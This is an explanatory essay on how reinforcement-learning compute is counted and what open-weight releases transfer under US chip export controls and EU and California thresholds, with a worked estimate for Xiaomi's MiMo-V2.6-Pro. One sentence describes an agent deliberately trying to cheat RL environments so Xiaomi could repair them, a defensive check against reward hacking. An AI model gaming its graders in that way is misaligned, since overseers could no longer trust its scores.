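# Reinforcement-learning compute and what a released model's weights contain

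## What does it mean to say that weights contain compute?

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents consist of a program and a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the values of the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. The United States restricts exports of the chips, largely to limit the AI that China can build, while some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. One could therefore say that the chips' work travels with the file, or that the weights contain compute.

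The phrase "weights contain compute" suited a period when nearly all of the computing went into a single training stage, pretraining. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), has since grown, and it uses computing differently. Whether the phrase still holds depends first on which of several things it means.

### From pretraining to a public download

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains how a model gets its weights. Developers first design the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and write it in code. At that point the outputs are meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the model while an optimisation algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the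 weights to improve them. Most of the value is in the weights, because architectures are often public, or at least easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train.

Pretraining a language model mostly consists of training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has had no practice at carrying a task through to a correct result.

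An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, as capable examples. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights only 11 days later, on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. Once weights are public, the developer can no longer control them, which is where Khawam (2026) starts his analysis in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

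Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware that can run it. Some open models run on a personal device and others need specialised hardware, which is why Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes open weights as usable by anyone with access to the necessary computing power.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it based on its scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow a single step.

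They start with a batch of 48 mathematics problems. For each problem the model writes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, which makes 768 in all. A rollout may run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and another 2,048 of solution, so one step can call for about 11 million tokens of writing. A grader, the program or model that scores rollouts, then gives each one a mark. What matters for the update is how a rollout compares with the other attempts at the same problem:

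advantage = score of the rollout − average score of its group

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The group average is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the token choices in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong rollouts less likely, with a cap on how much any one choice can count. The very slightly changed model then attempts the next batch. The longest run in the study had 7,400 such steps.

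If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The chips have generated 16 long answers that don't change the weights. Khatri and colleagues filter such problems out of the update, but only after generating the rollouts.

The work can also be split between two groups of chips. The generators only write rollouts, and the trainers compute the updates and send new weights back to the generators. In the arrangement that worked best in the study, the generators keep writing while the trainers update, so neither group waits long for the other.

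Writing rollouts is inference, the same process a model uses to answer a user's question. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) stresses how much inference RL needs, since developers may generate anywhere from a handful to hundreds of rollouts per question, and each takes chip time. Mathematics answers are convenient to grade because a program can check them. For tasks with no single right answer, the grader is often another language model that follows a written marking scheme and also needs chips.

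Pretraining uses compute to learn from data that mostly already exists, whereas in RL the model must first generate its own training data, called rollouts. The released file holds only the accumulated adjustments to the weights, not the rollouts.

### What the chip controls restrict

US controls on advanced AI chips, which date from October 2022, require a licence to ship certain chips, and computers built around them, to China and other countries of concern. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 definition, a chip is in the upper controlled class if its "total processing performance", a score for arithmetic speed, reaches 4,800, or if it reaches 1,600 and the chip has enough performance per unit of area. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial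 to case-by-case review, so some of these exports may be approved.

Exporters also need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even if it operates elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained in May. In November the Bureau extended the controls to rented computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800-point mark, or fewer faster ones. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026),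 is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "super intelligence" in the rule).

The 2025 framework would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted models with public weights. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

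The supposed loophole is that a developer with the chips can do the training and publish the result, and someone who could not have bought or rented those chips can then download it. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them". Amodei still wants to keep the export controls on chips, both for training and for running models. A commentary in Just Security argues that controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

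Most of the capable open models now come from China, and weights do not move only from American laboratories to Chinese users. The downloader may equally be a company in Brazil, a government under an arms embargo or another Chinese laboratory. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American bans on computing exports.

### Three literal meanings

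A file of weights does no arithmetic until someone runs it on a chip, so "contains compute" is a figure of speech. The phrase can refer to at least three quantities.

Spent compute is all the computing used to produce a given set of weights. The developer did this computing before the release, so nothing that happens afterward can change the amount.

Replacement compute is the compute a recipient would need today to produce equally capable weights if the release did not exist. It depends on the date, what the recipient knows, and what else the recipient can get.

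Retained information is what training has stored in the weights, as distinct from the computing that it took to put it there.

An invented example shows how they differ. A company has lost the twelve-digit code to a safe and sets a computer to try all 10^12 combinations. At a million tries a second, one chip needs about 278 hours to go through the list, and the code turns up near the end. An employee writes the code on a slip of paper and pins it to a public noticeboard.

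The spent compute is about 278 chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour. The retained information is twelve digits, or about 40 bits, and would be the same if the first guess had been right. The replacement compute averages 139 chip-hours, because someone starting a fresh search without the slip would on average find the code halfway through. If a locksmith then discovers that the manufacturer always derives the last six digits from the first six by a simple rule, only a million combinations are left to try, and the replacement compute drops to at most one second. The spent compute is still 278 chip-hours, and the code on the slip still opens the safe.

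Like the slip, a model's weights can be valuable even if they store little information. The slip's value has little to do with its length, since 40 bits are enough to open the safe, so a finding that some stage of training stores little information would not by itself show that a downloader gains little from that stage. The value of both also depends on who receives them. The slip saves the locksmith only a second, but it gives someone who owns no computer something they could not have got otherwise.

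The same gaps appear in real models. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on their whole study, much of it to find out which versions of RL work well at scale. Their longest run took 100,000. A laboratory that reads the paper can adopt the recipe and skip most of the comparisons, which lowers its replacement compute even though it has downloaded no weights. As for retained information, the longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights, and RL of this kind changes the values of weights without adding new ones. Stored at 16 bits each, the weights fill 16 gigabytes both before and after the run, so the file size doesn't indicate how long the chips ran.

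Policy documents switch between these meanings, usually without harm. The Bureau's 2025 framework set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which is a measure of spent compute. The Bureau justified the threshold by calling training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. But it argued for guarding weights on the ground that countries of concern could not train their own models without thousands of advanced chips, which is a claim about replacement compute. The framework also waived the licence requirement for any closed model weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to divert it. That waiver makes sense only in terms of replacement compute. Such a model might have taken an enormous amount of computing to train, but its replacement compute was close to zero because a better model was free to download.

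When training meant pretraining, the number of operations was a tolerable measure of three things, because more operations generally meant more data absorbed into more weights, a better model, and a higher cost to match it. RL makes that single measure less reliable, because it can use a great deal of chip time to produce a judgment of right or wrong.

### Controlled compute and RL share

Controlled compute is computing done on chips whose export a government restricts. The term describes the hardware and doesn't imply that anyone broke the law. An American laboratory training on its own advanced chips in Texas uses controlled compute, and so does a Chinese company that uses the same kind of chip under licence, through a rented data centre or by smuggling. Computing on Chinese-made chips that the American rules don't reach is not controlled compute. Two models with the same spent compute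 can therefore differ greatly in controlled compute, which matters for any claim that a release undoes the export controls.

The RL share is RL compute divided by the sum of pretraining and RL compute. Many published figures instead give RL compute as a percentage of pretraining compute alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from early 2025, Khatri and colleagues put RL at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, which makes the RL share 3.6%. The two measures are close when RL compute is this small, but when it equals pretraining compute, RL is 100% of pretraining and the RL share is 50%. Figures also need a unit, because a share counted in chip-hours may differ from one counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

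RL's share of compute can also rise with or without an increase in the total compute spent. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on pretraining and 4 on RL, so that RL's share is just under 4%. If the developer keeps the pretraining and raises RL to 100 units, the share rises to 50% and the total compute spent nearly doubles. If the developer instead splits the original 104 units evenly, the share also rises to 50%, but the total stays the same.

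Neither calculation measures what the recipient gains, which depends on what the recipient could already do. A laboratory with a good base model and plenty of chips would have to reproduce only the RL. A user without access to advanced chips could reproduce neither stage, however the compute was divided between them. If RL grows from a few percent of training compute to half or more, which of the three quantities changes, and for whom?

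## Which computing counts as RL, and in what unit?

In September 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, released the weights of a large model called MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Unusually, it also disclosed that the model's RL cost $2.62 million, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Whether that is a lot depends on which computing the figure covers and whether one counts arithmetic operations, chip time or money. RL's share of the model's training is under 1% by one defensible method and close to 20% by another.

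### What belongs in the count

Updating the weights is the part of RL that changes the model, but it made up less than half of Xiaomi's RL cost. The company's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026), describes steps of 1,568 tasks, about two-thirds of them programming, with 16 rollouts per task, or 25,088 rollouts per step. The model works as an agent, opening files, running programs and reacting to the results, so rollouts average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Counting only the updates would leave out almost $1.5 million.

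Xiaomi's token figures cover only the rollouts it trained on, but the model generated more. Like Khatri and colleagues, Xiaomi drops a task when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail. Its software estimates how many tasks from each source will remain after this filter and starts enough of them to fill the batch. If half remain, the model has to attempt two tasks for every one used in training. Unfinished rollouts also add computation. They pause when a batch is full, and once the weights have been updated, the model has to reprocess all their tokens before continuing them.

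Grading programming tasks takes more computing than grading mathematics, where a program can compare two answers. Most of Xiaomi's programming tasks come with automated tests, but a solution can pass them and still be clumsy or copied from a published fix. For many tasks, a second language model therefore reads the code of all 16 attempts side by side, runs further tests if needed, and ranks the solutions that passed. Some developers also train a separate model to do the grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, notes that this may require generating millions of responses, and that compute rules don't count the computing involved.

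Much of a released model's ability may also come from RL done on other models. Xiaomi built an earlier model this way, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It trained specialist models in separate fields and then trained one model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. MiMo-V2.6-Pro went through a similar stage after its main RL run, with some of its teachers trained by RL and others on written demonstrations. In that stage the model learned from its teachers' judgments, so looking at that stage alone would miss the RL that went into the teachers. Epoch AI lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the student's training data. It notes that policies typically count only the first.

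Making the tasks also takes compute. Before a programming task entered Xiaomi's RL run, an agent attempted it four times and another agent checked whether the tests had judged those attempts correctly. A third agent tried to cheat in the prepared environments, and Xiaomi kept repairing them until that agent could no longer do so. All of this is inference, and none of it happens during RL. Xiaomi also put the model through a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and RL, using examples of agents at work. That stage could count as pretraining, because the model learns from existing data, or as RL, because its purpose is to prepare the model for RL. Generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls an extreme case.

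The last item is failed runs. In MiMo, a router selects which of a layer's 384 sub-networks will process each token. Xiaomi tried RL on the Pro model with the router free to change. Over the first 20 steps the load became so uneven that the busiest sub-network in one layer was getting 16 times the average, and Xiaomi froze the router for the released run. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's public training dashboard showed a cost of $806,349 at step 12 of the released run, or about $67,000 a step. At that price, 20 steps of the trial would have cost about $1.3 million, half the cost of the run that produced the released model.

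Across whole companies, such exploratory work costs far more than the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the research computing bills of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of training each company's released models, including pretraining and post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL). Because companies pay for computing months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put the share at 9.6% of $5 billion.

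The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40% of its total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to 12.2%, which is too low because they could not remove Hailuo's research costs from the denominator. Even so, all three companies spent between four and ten times as much on research computing as on final runs. The rest of the research spending paid for small trials, synthetic data and models that were never released, but how much of it was RL is unknown.

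A workable rule for comparing RL with pretraining is to count whatever someone with the same base model and the full recipe would have to run again. This includes every rollout, even the discarded ones, as well as the grading, the updates and any specialist models whose abilities end up in the final model. It excludes the router trial, since a reader of Xiaomi's report knows to freeze the router. Pretraining also has abandoned trials, and counting them on only one side would distort RL's share. Whether building synthetic tasks counts depends on what the developer publishes. Xiaomi released about 7,000 of its tasks, and anyone who uses those doesn't have to build them.

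### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Two people who agree on the boundary can still report very different shares. A chip-hour counts in full even if the chip spends part of it waiting, whereas a count of operations takes in only the arithmetic. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves, connects them:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

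Multiplying by the hourly price of a chip then gives dollars.

RL has low utilisation mainly because a model must finish each token of a rollout before starting the next. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight they fetch from memory for all of them. A chip generating a single rollout does only two operations with each weight it fetches. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, can do about 989 trillion operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes of memory in that time. With one byte per weight, an H800 generating a single rollout would run at less than 1% of its peak.

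Developers get around this by writing many rollouts at once, so that one fetch serves them all. But each rollout needs memory for its own record of earlier tokens, and the longer the rollouts, the fewer fit on a chip. Agents make this worse because they stop to wait for programs to finish, so Xiaomi moves a waiting rollout's record off the chip to make room for another. The company's prices hint at the difference between reading and writing. The arithmetic per token is about the same, but Xiaomi charges customers $0.435 per million tokens that the model reads and $0.87 per million that it writes, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*.

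Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, but their appendix gives 1–10% for RL. They don't explain the discrepancy, which affects any conversion from chip-hours to FLOP. Suppose a developer gives RL as many chip-hours as pretraining, with utilisation at 5% for RL and 25% for pretraining. RL's share is then 50% in chip-hours but 17% in FLOP, because RL did a fifth as much arithmetic in the same number of chip-hours. So when a developer suggests that RL has caught up with pretraining, as xAI did with Grok 4, whether that is true can depend on which unit is used.

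RL's share of compute is similar in dollars and chip-hours only if both stages use similar chips at similar prices. If a developer generates rollouts on older, cheaper chips, RL's share will be lower in dollars than in chip-hours.

Published estimates can conflict even for a single model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues put RL at 3.75% of pretraining in chip-hours, whereas Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth of pretraining compute. The difference in unit can't explain the gap. If RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, its percentage should be higher in chip-hours than in operations, but here it is about five times lower. At least one of the estimates is probably well off.

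Training steps are useless as a unit because the number of tokens per step varies so widely. Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL method for its MAI-Thinking-1 model that keeps improving results "over many thousands of steps". Xiaomi took only 30 steps, but each contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, compared with at most 11 million in the study by Khatri and colleagues. The longest run in that study had 7,400 steps and could have produced about 81 billion tokens if every rollout had reached its maximum length, which equals the low end of Xiaomi's total for 30 steps.

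### MiMo-V2.6-Pro worked through

Xiaomi has published enough to calculate the RL share in more than one unit. The following estimate, which is not Xiaomi's, combines the company's figures with an assumed chip, hourly price and utilisation, because the report does not specify the chip or its hourly price.

The 30 steps appear to be the whole main RL run. Xiaomi's timeline of the run has 30 steps, and TechNode and Franzen both report that the $2.62 million covered 30 steps, about 750,000 rollouts and under six days. The rollout count is consistent with 30 steps of 25,088 rollouts, which total 752,640. The main run does not include the specialists or the final distillation.

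Pretraining is the easier side. Running a token through a model takes about two operations for each weight involved, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights, but because of the router only 42 billion of them are active for any one token. Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

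For RL, 30 steps of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens make 81 to 111 billion tokens. Each needs two operations per active weight when the model writes or reads it during the rollout, and six more in the update:

8 × 42 billion × (81 to 111 billion) ≈ 2.7 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The RL share in FLOP is then 0.4–0.5%. The dashboard that 爱范儿 described showed fewer tokens, 25.1 billion after 12 steps, or about 2.1 billion a step. The gap may be due to rollouts growing longer as training went on. Either way, a lower token count would make the share smaller.

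The RL share is quite different when measured in money. Denain and Wu use the H800 as their standard chip, priced at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour and 15–35% utilisation, MiMo's pretraining would have taken 6 to 14 million chip-hours and cost $12 million to $28 million. With RL at $2.62 million, the RL share in dollars is 8–18%, or 6–22% over the full range of prices. The share in chip-hours is the same as the share in dollars if Xiaomi used the same kind of chip at the same price for both stages. If Xiaomi pretrained in FP8, a less precise number format that lets chips calculate faster, pretraining would have been cheaper and the RL share at $2 an hour would be 12–25%.

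Low utilisation could make RL's share more than 20 times larger in dollars than in operations. At $2 an hour, $2.62 million buys 1.31 million chip-hours, in which H800s running at full speed could do 4.7 × 10^24 operations. The RL total above is 0.6–0.8% of that, so utilisation would have to be below the lowest figure in Denain and Wu's appendix.

In an update the text already exists, so the chips can process it in bulk, as they do in pretraining, and one would expect utilisation of roughly 15–35%. The 43.5% of the money that went on updates would buy about 570,000 chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of only 1.0–1.4%. That looks implausibly low, which suggests that the simple formula leaves something out.

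The biggest known omission is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The compute it needs grows with the length of the text. In 60 of MiMo's 70 layers, attention covers only 128 other tokens, which takes little compute. In the other ten, it covers all earlier tokens. The dimensions in *MiMo-V2.6* imply that, for each token processed, those ten layers together need about 820,000 operations per earlier token. Halfway through a rollout of 130,000 tokens, that comes to 53 billion operations per token, on top of the 84 billion that the formula allows for running a token through the active weights. Attention would therefore add roughly 50–75% to the RL total. Very uneven rollout lengths would raise this figure, and splitting rollouts into separate conversations would lower it. The pretraining total also omits attention. Xiaomi pretrained on passages of 32,000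 tokens at first and 256,000 later, so correcting that total would cancel part of the effect on RL's share.

Discarded rollouts and grading matter less. If Xiaomi threw away as many rollouts as it kept, the total would rise by a quarter, because writing rollouts accounts for two of the eight operations per token. Grading would add another 7% if it used as many operations per dollar as writing did. With these additions and attention included, RL comes to between 5.5 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, an RL share of about 1%, and the implied utilisation is still under 2%.

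A wrong assumption about the chip price seems unlikely to explain the low utilisation. For the updates to reach 15% utilisation with attention included, Xiaomi would need to have paid about $13 to $19 per H800-hour, many times the market rate. At that price, the run would have needed only about 1,000 to 1,400 chips for six days. Xiaomi writes of "thousands of GPUs", which fits better with the roughly 9,100 chips implied by a price of $2.

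Xiaomi's prices support the same conclusion without any assumption about chips. Generating the rollouts cost about $1.15 million, or $10 to $14 per million tokens that reached training. The company sells its model's output for $0.87 per million tokens. The comparison is loose, because a customer running an agent also pays for the model to reread its earlier work, and list prices may not cover costs. But the tokens that reached training cost 12 to 16 times the list price, which suggests that producing them was only part of the chips' work, or that the chips were idle much of the time.

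Xiaomi's account of the run suggests that chips spent some time waiting. Chip memory failed, the grader lost its network connection after step 14, and at one point a group of chips received over 30 times the average load while the others had little work. It is hard to tell from outside whether this adds up to a factor of ten.

One can also estimate the number of operations from the cost. If the chips achieved the 5–20% of peak throughput that Denain and Wu assume for RL, 1.31 million chip-hours would have produced 2.3 to 9.3 × 10^23 operations, several times more than any of the corrections above can account for.

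| How the RL share of MiMo-V2.6-Pro is estimated | RL share |
|---|---|
| FLOP, from trained tokens only | 0.4–0.5% |
| FLOP, adding attention, grading and an equal number of discarded rollouts to RL | 0.7–1.1% |
| FLOP, from the cost at $2 per H800-hour and 5–20% utilisation | 3–11% |
| Dollars, at $2 per H800-hour | 8–18% |

The dollar estimate is the more trustworthy of the two main estimates because it starts from a bill that Xiaomi has published and needs assumptions only about pretraining, which is well understood. The FLOP estimate starts from a token count that may cover only a fraction of the work. RL probably took between a tenth and a fifth of the chip time and between 1% and a few percent of the arithmetic. Chip time is the relevant measure for anyone concerned with access to chips, because nobody else can use a chip while it waits for a rollout to finish.

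### What legal thresholds count

Lawmakers have nevertheless written their compute thresholds in operations, the unit in which RL looks smallest. Epoch AI describes the usual approach as adding pretraining and post-training compute and comparing the sum with a fixed number. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, worked this way. RL counts toward the total because it is part of post-training. But the order did not include the generation of synthetic data, and a rollout is text that a model writes for use in its own training. A developer who considered rollouts synthetic data could therefore have reported only the compute used to update the model, omitting the compute used to generate the rollouts.

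In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce Entry 4E091, the American control on the weights of closed models. The entry had no special provision for RL, which would have counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations with the rest of training. The Bureau added a 25% test for models derived from open ones, so that a modest amount of further training would not bring an otherwise exempt model under control. MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have been exempt on two separate grounds, because it is an open model and because its training used about a thirteenth of the threshold compute.

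The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Its definition of training covers the methods a developer uses to improve a model's abilities before deployment, and expressly includes synthetic data. On a natural reading, this includes rollouts as well as updates. By the simple formula, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is at about three-quarters of the threshold. Adding any of the RL estimates above would not put it over the threshold, though including attention and mid-training might.

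The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept compute estimates based on either the model's size and the number of tokens, or the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation. The two methods should roughly agree for pretraining. For MiMo's RL, the token method gives about 3 × 10^22 operations, while the chip method gives 4.7 × 10^23, about 15 times as many, at an assumed utilisation of 10%. Xiaomi could measure the true utilisation, but an outsider checking its figures would have to guess.

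Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for its modification if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for models below the systemic-risk level is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. An RL run the size of Xiaomi's uses almost exactly that much compute by the token method, so whether it counted as a major modification could depend on whether the company included its discarded rollouts. The same run would be well under a tenth of the threshold if the threshold were a third of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's actual pretraining compute.

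California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total explicitly includes RL, along with the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A developer who starts from a downloaded model therefore has to add the original developer's compute to its own. The definition does not specify whether RL compute includes rollouts and graders or only the updates.

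A company that adds its own RL to downloaded weights, as the coding-tool maker Cursor did for Composer 2.5, would be treated differently by a rule that keeps a running total of compute and one that tests the proportion added. Suppose the company uses as many chip-hours for RL as the original developer used for pretraining, but its utilisation is 5% and the developer's was 25%. It has doubled the chip-hours used to train the model but added only 20% to the operations, which is below Europe's one-third threshold and would have been below the 25% threshold in the American rule.

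## How large has RL become next to pretraining?

In published figures for open-weight models, RL ranges from under 1% to nearly a fifth of training. The only claim that RL has nearly matched pretraining is about xAI's closed model Grok 4, and it comes from a presentation slide with no unit of measurement.

The table converts each figure into an RL share, so a developer's "10% of pretraining" becomes 9%. Where a figure covers all post-training, it includes training on written demonstrations and other methods, so the share for RL alone is lower.

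| Date | Model | Weights | RL share | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.2% (all post-training) | Chip-hours | Developer |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Open | 3.6% | Chip-hours | Calculated from developer's figures |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Under 5% (all post-training) | Not stated | Outside estimate |
| Apr 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Open | 0.5% | Chip-hours | Calculated from developers' figures |
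| Apr 2025 | o3 | Closed | Unknown; about ten times the RL of o1 | Not stated | Developer |
| Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Open | Unknown; 258,000 chip-hours of RL | Chip-hours | Developer |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | Closed | About 50% | Not stated | Developer's slide |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4, if the slide meant chip time | Closed | 17–35% | FLOP | Outside estimate |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | Unknown; total probably below GPT-4.5 | FLOP | Outside estimate |
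| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | Over 9% (all post-training) | "Cost" | Developer |
| Jan 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen models | Mostly open | About 5% (all post-training) | Not stated | Outside estimate |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | Unknown | – | – |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | Unknown | – | – |
| Sep 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 8–18% | Dollars | Calculated from developer's bill |
| Oct 2026 | An Indian-language model | Open | At most 2% | Chip-hours | Calculated from developer's figures |
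| 2026 | Most Claude models | Closed | Unknown; total below 10^26 | FLOP | Developer |

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek's chip-hours allow the cleanest comparison because two of its models share a base. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million H800-hours, and post-training took about 5,000. To make R1-Zero, the company ran RL on the same base model for about 100,000 H800-hours, twenty times as many as V3's entire post-training. The RL run used 3.75% as many chip-hours as pretraining, which is the figure Khatri and colleagues quote.

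The chip-hours also help to settle the conflict between that percentage and Epoch AI's estimate of one-fifth, which was almost certainly too high. V3 has 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In 100,000 chip-hours at full speed, H800s could do 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 11% of that. Even with FP8, which doubles the speed, the chips would have had to run almost without pause to reach a fifth. At a more realistic utilisation of 5–20%, R1-Zero's RL took between 0.5% and 2% as many operations as pretraining.

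DeepSeek put the post-training budget of V3.2, released in December 2025, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If that refers to the 2.664 million GPU-hours used to pretrain V3, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for R1-Zero's RL eleven months earlier. DeepSeek gave no upper limit, but the share was presumably below 20%, because a company that wanted to advertise its RL would have quoted the higher figure.

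Even with a full set of chip-hours for DeepSeek-V4, people could still disagree about which to count as RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That makes about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. For post-training, DeepSeek dropped the stage in which V3.2 had practised different kinds of tasks together through RL. Instead, it trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, first on demonstrations and then with RL. It also ran RL under different settings to produce models that reason briefly or at length. The final model then generated its own attempts at tasks, and training moved its probabilities for each next token toward those of the relevant specialist.

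As with Xiaomi's specialists, the total should include all of this earlier RL, even though the last stage contains none. It should also include the RL that DeepSeek used to make V4 a better grader, since V4 judges attempts at tasks that have no checkable answer. DeepSeek's description of this pipeline gives neither chip-hours nor token counts for any of the RL.

At the number of operations per chip-hour that DeepSeek achieved with V3, pretraining V4-Pro would need about 7.9 million H800-hours. RL would match that if each of ten specialists received 790,000 hours, nearly eight times as much as R1-Zero. By comparison, Xiaomi's main RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro took about 1.3 million chip-hours, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, RL for all ten specialists would cost about $16 million. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek spent this much, but the sum is small enough that it could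 have.

### Other open-weight developers

Nvidia's RL share is one of the lowest. It reported about 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it built from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had used 30.8 million H100-hours to train that model, so the RL share is under 0.5%. Nvidia's RL run used more chip-hours than DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, but its share is smaller because Meta's model, which has no router to limit how many weights each token uses, had taken more than eleven times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek's V3.

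MiniMax said that the RL for MiniMax-M1 used 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. It gave no matching figure for pretraining. The stock-exchange filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, which Denain and Wu used to estimate the cost of final training runs, don't separate RL from other research computing. No figure for RL's share of training compute appears to be public for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

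Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated post-training for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% of pretraining compute in January 2026. They thought most Chinese laboratories were still at an early stage of scaling RL, partly because China had few companies selling RL training tasks. They don't explain how they arrived at 5% or whether "compute" means chip time or operations.

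A much smaller project published the most detailed figures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours used for each stage of a released model for Indian languages: about 35,000 on Nvidia H200s for continued pretraining, 17,000 for training on demonstrations and 763 for RL. RL therefore used about 2% as many chip-hours as continued pretraining. The ratio to all pretraining is probably lower, because continued pretraining normally starts from an already pretrained model, and the list doesn't include the hours for that earlier work. The list also leaves out tests, retries and abandoned runs, which is appropriate for a comparison of final runs.

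The highest RL share calculated for released weights is still MiMo-V2.6-Pro's, at 8–18% in dollars. Someone who downloads a model may raise its RL share much further, as Cursor may have done with Composer 2.5, but the weights released by the original developer don't include that later RL.

### OpenAI and Google

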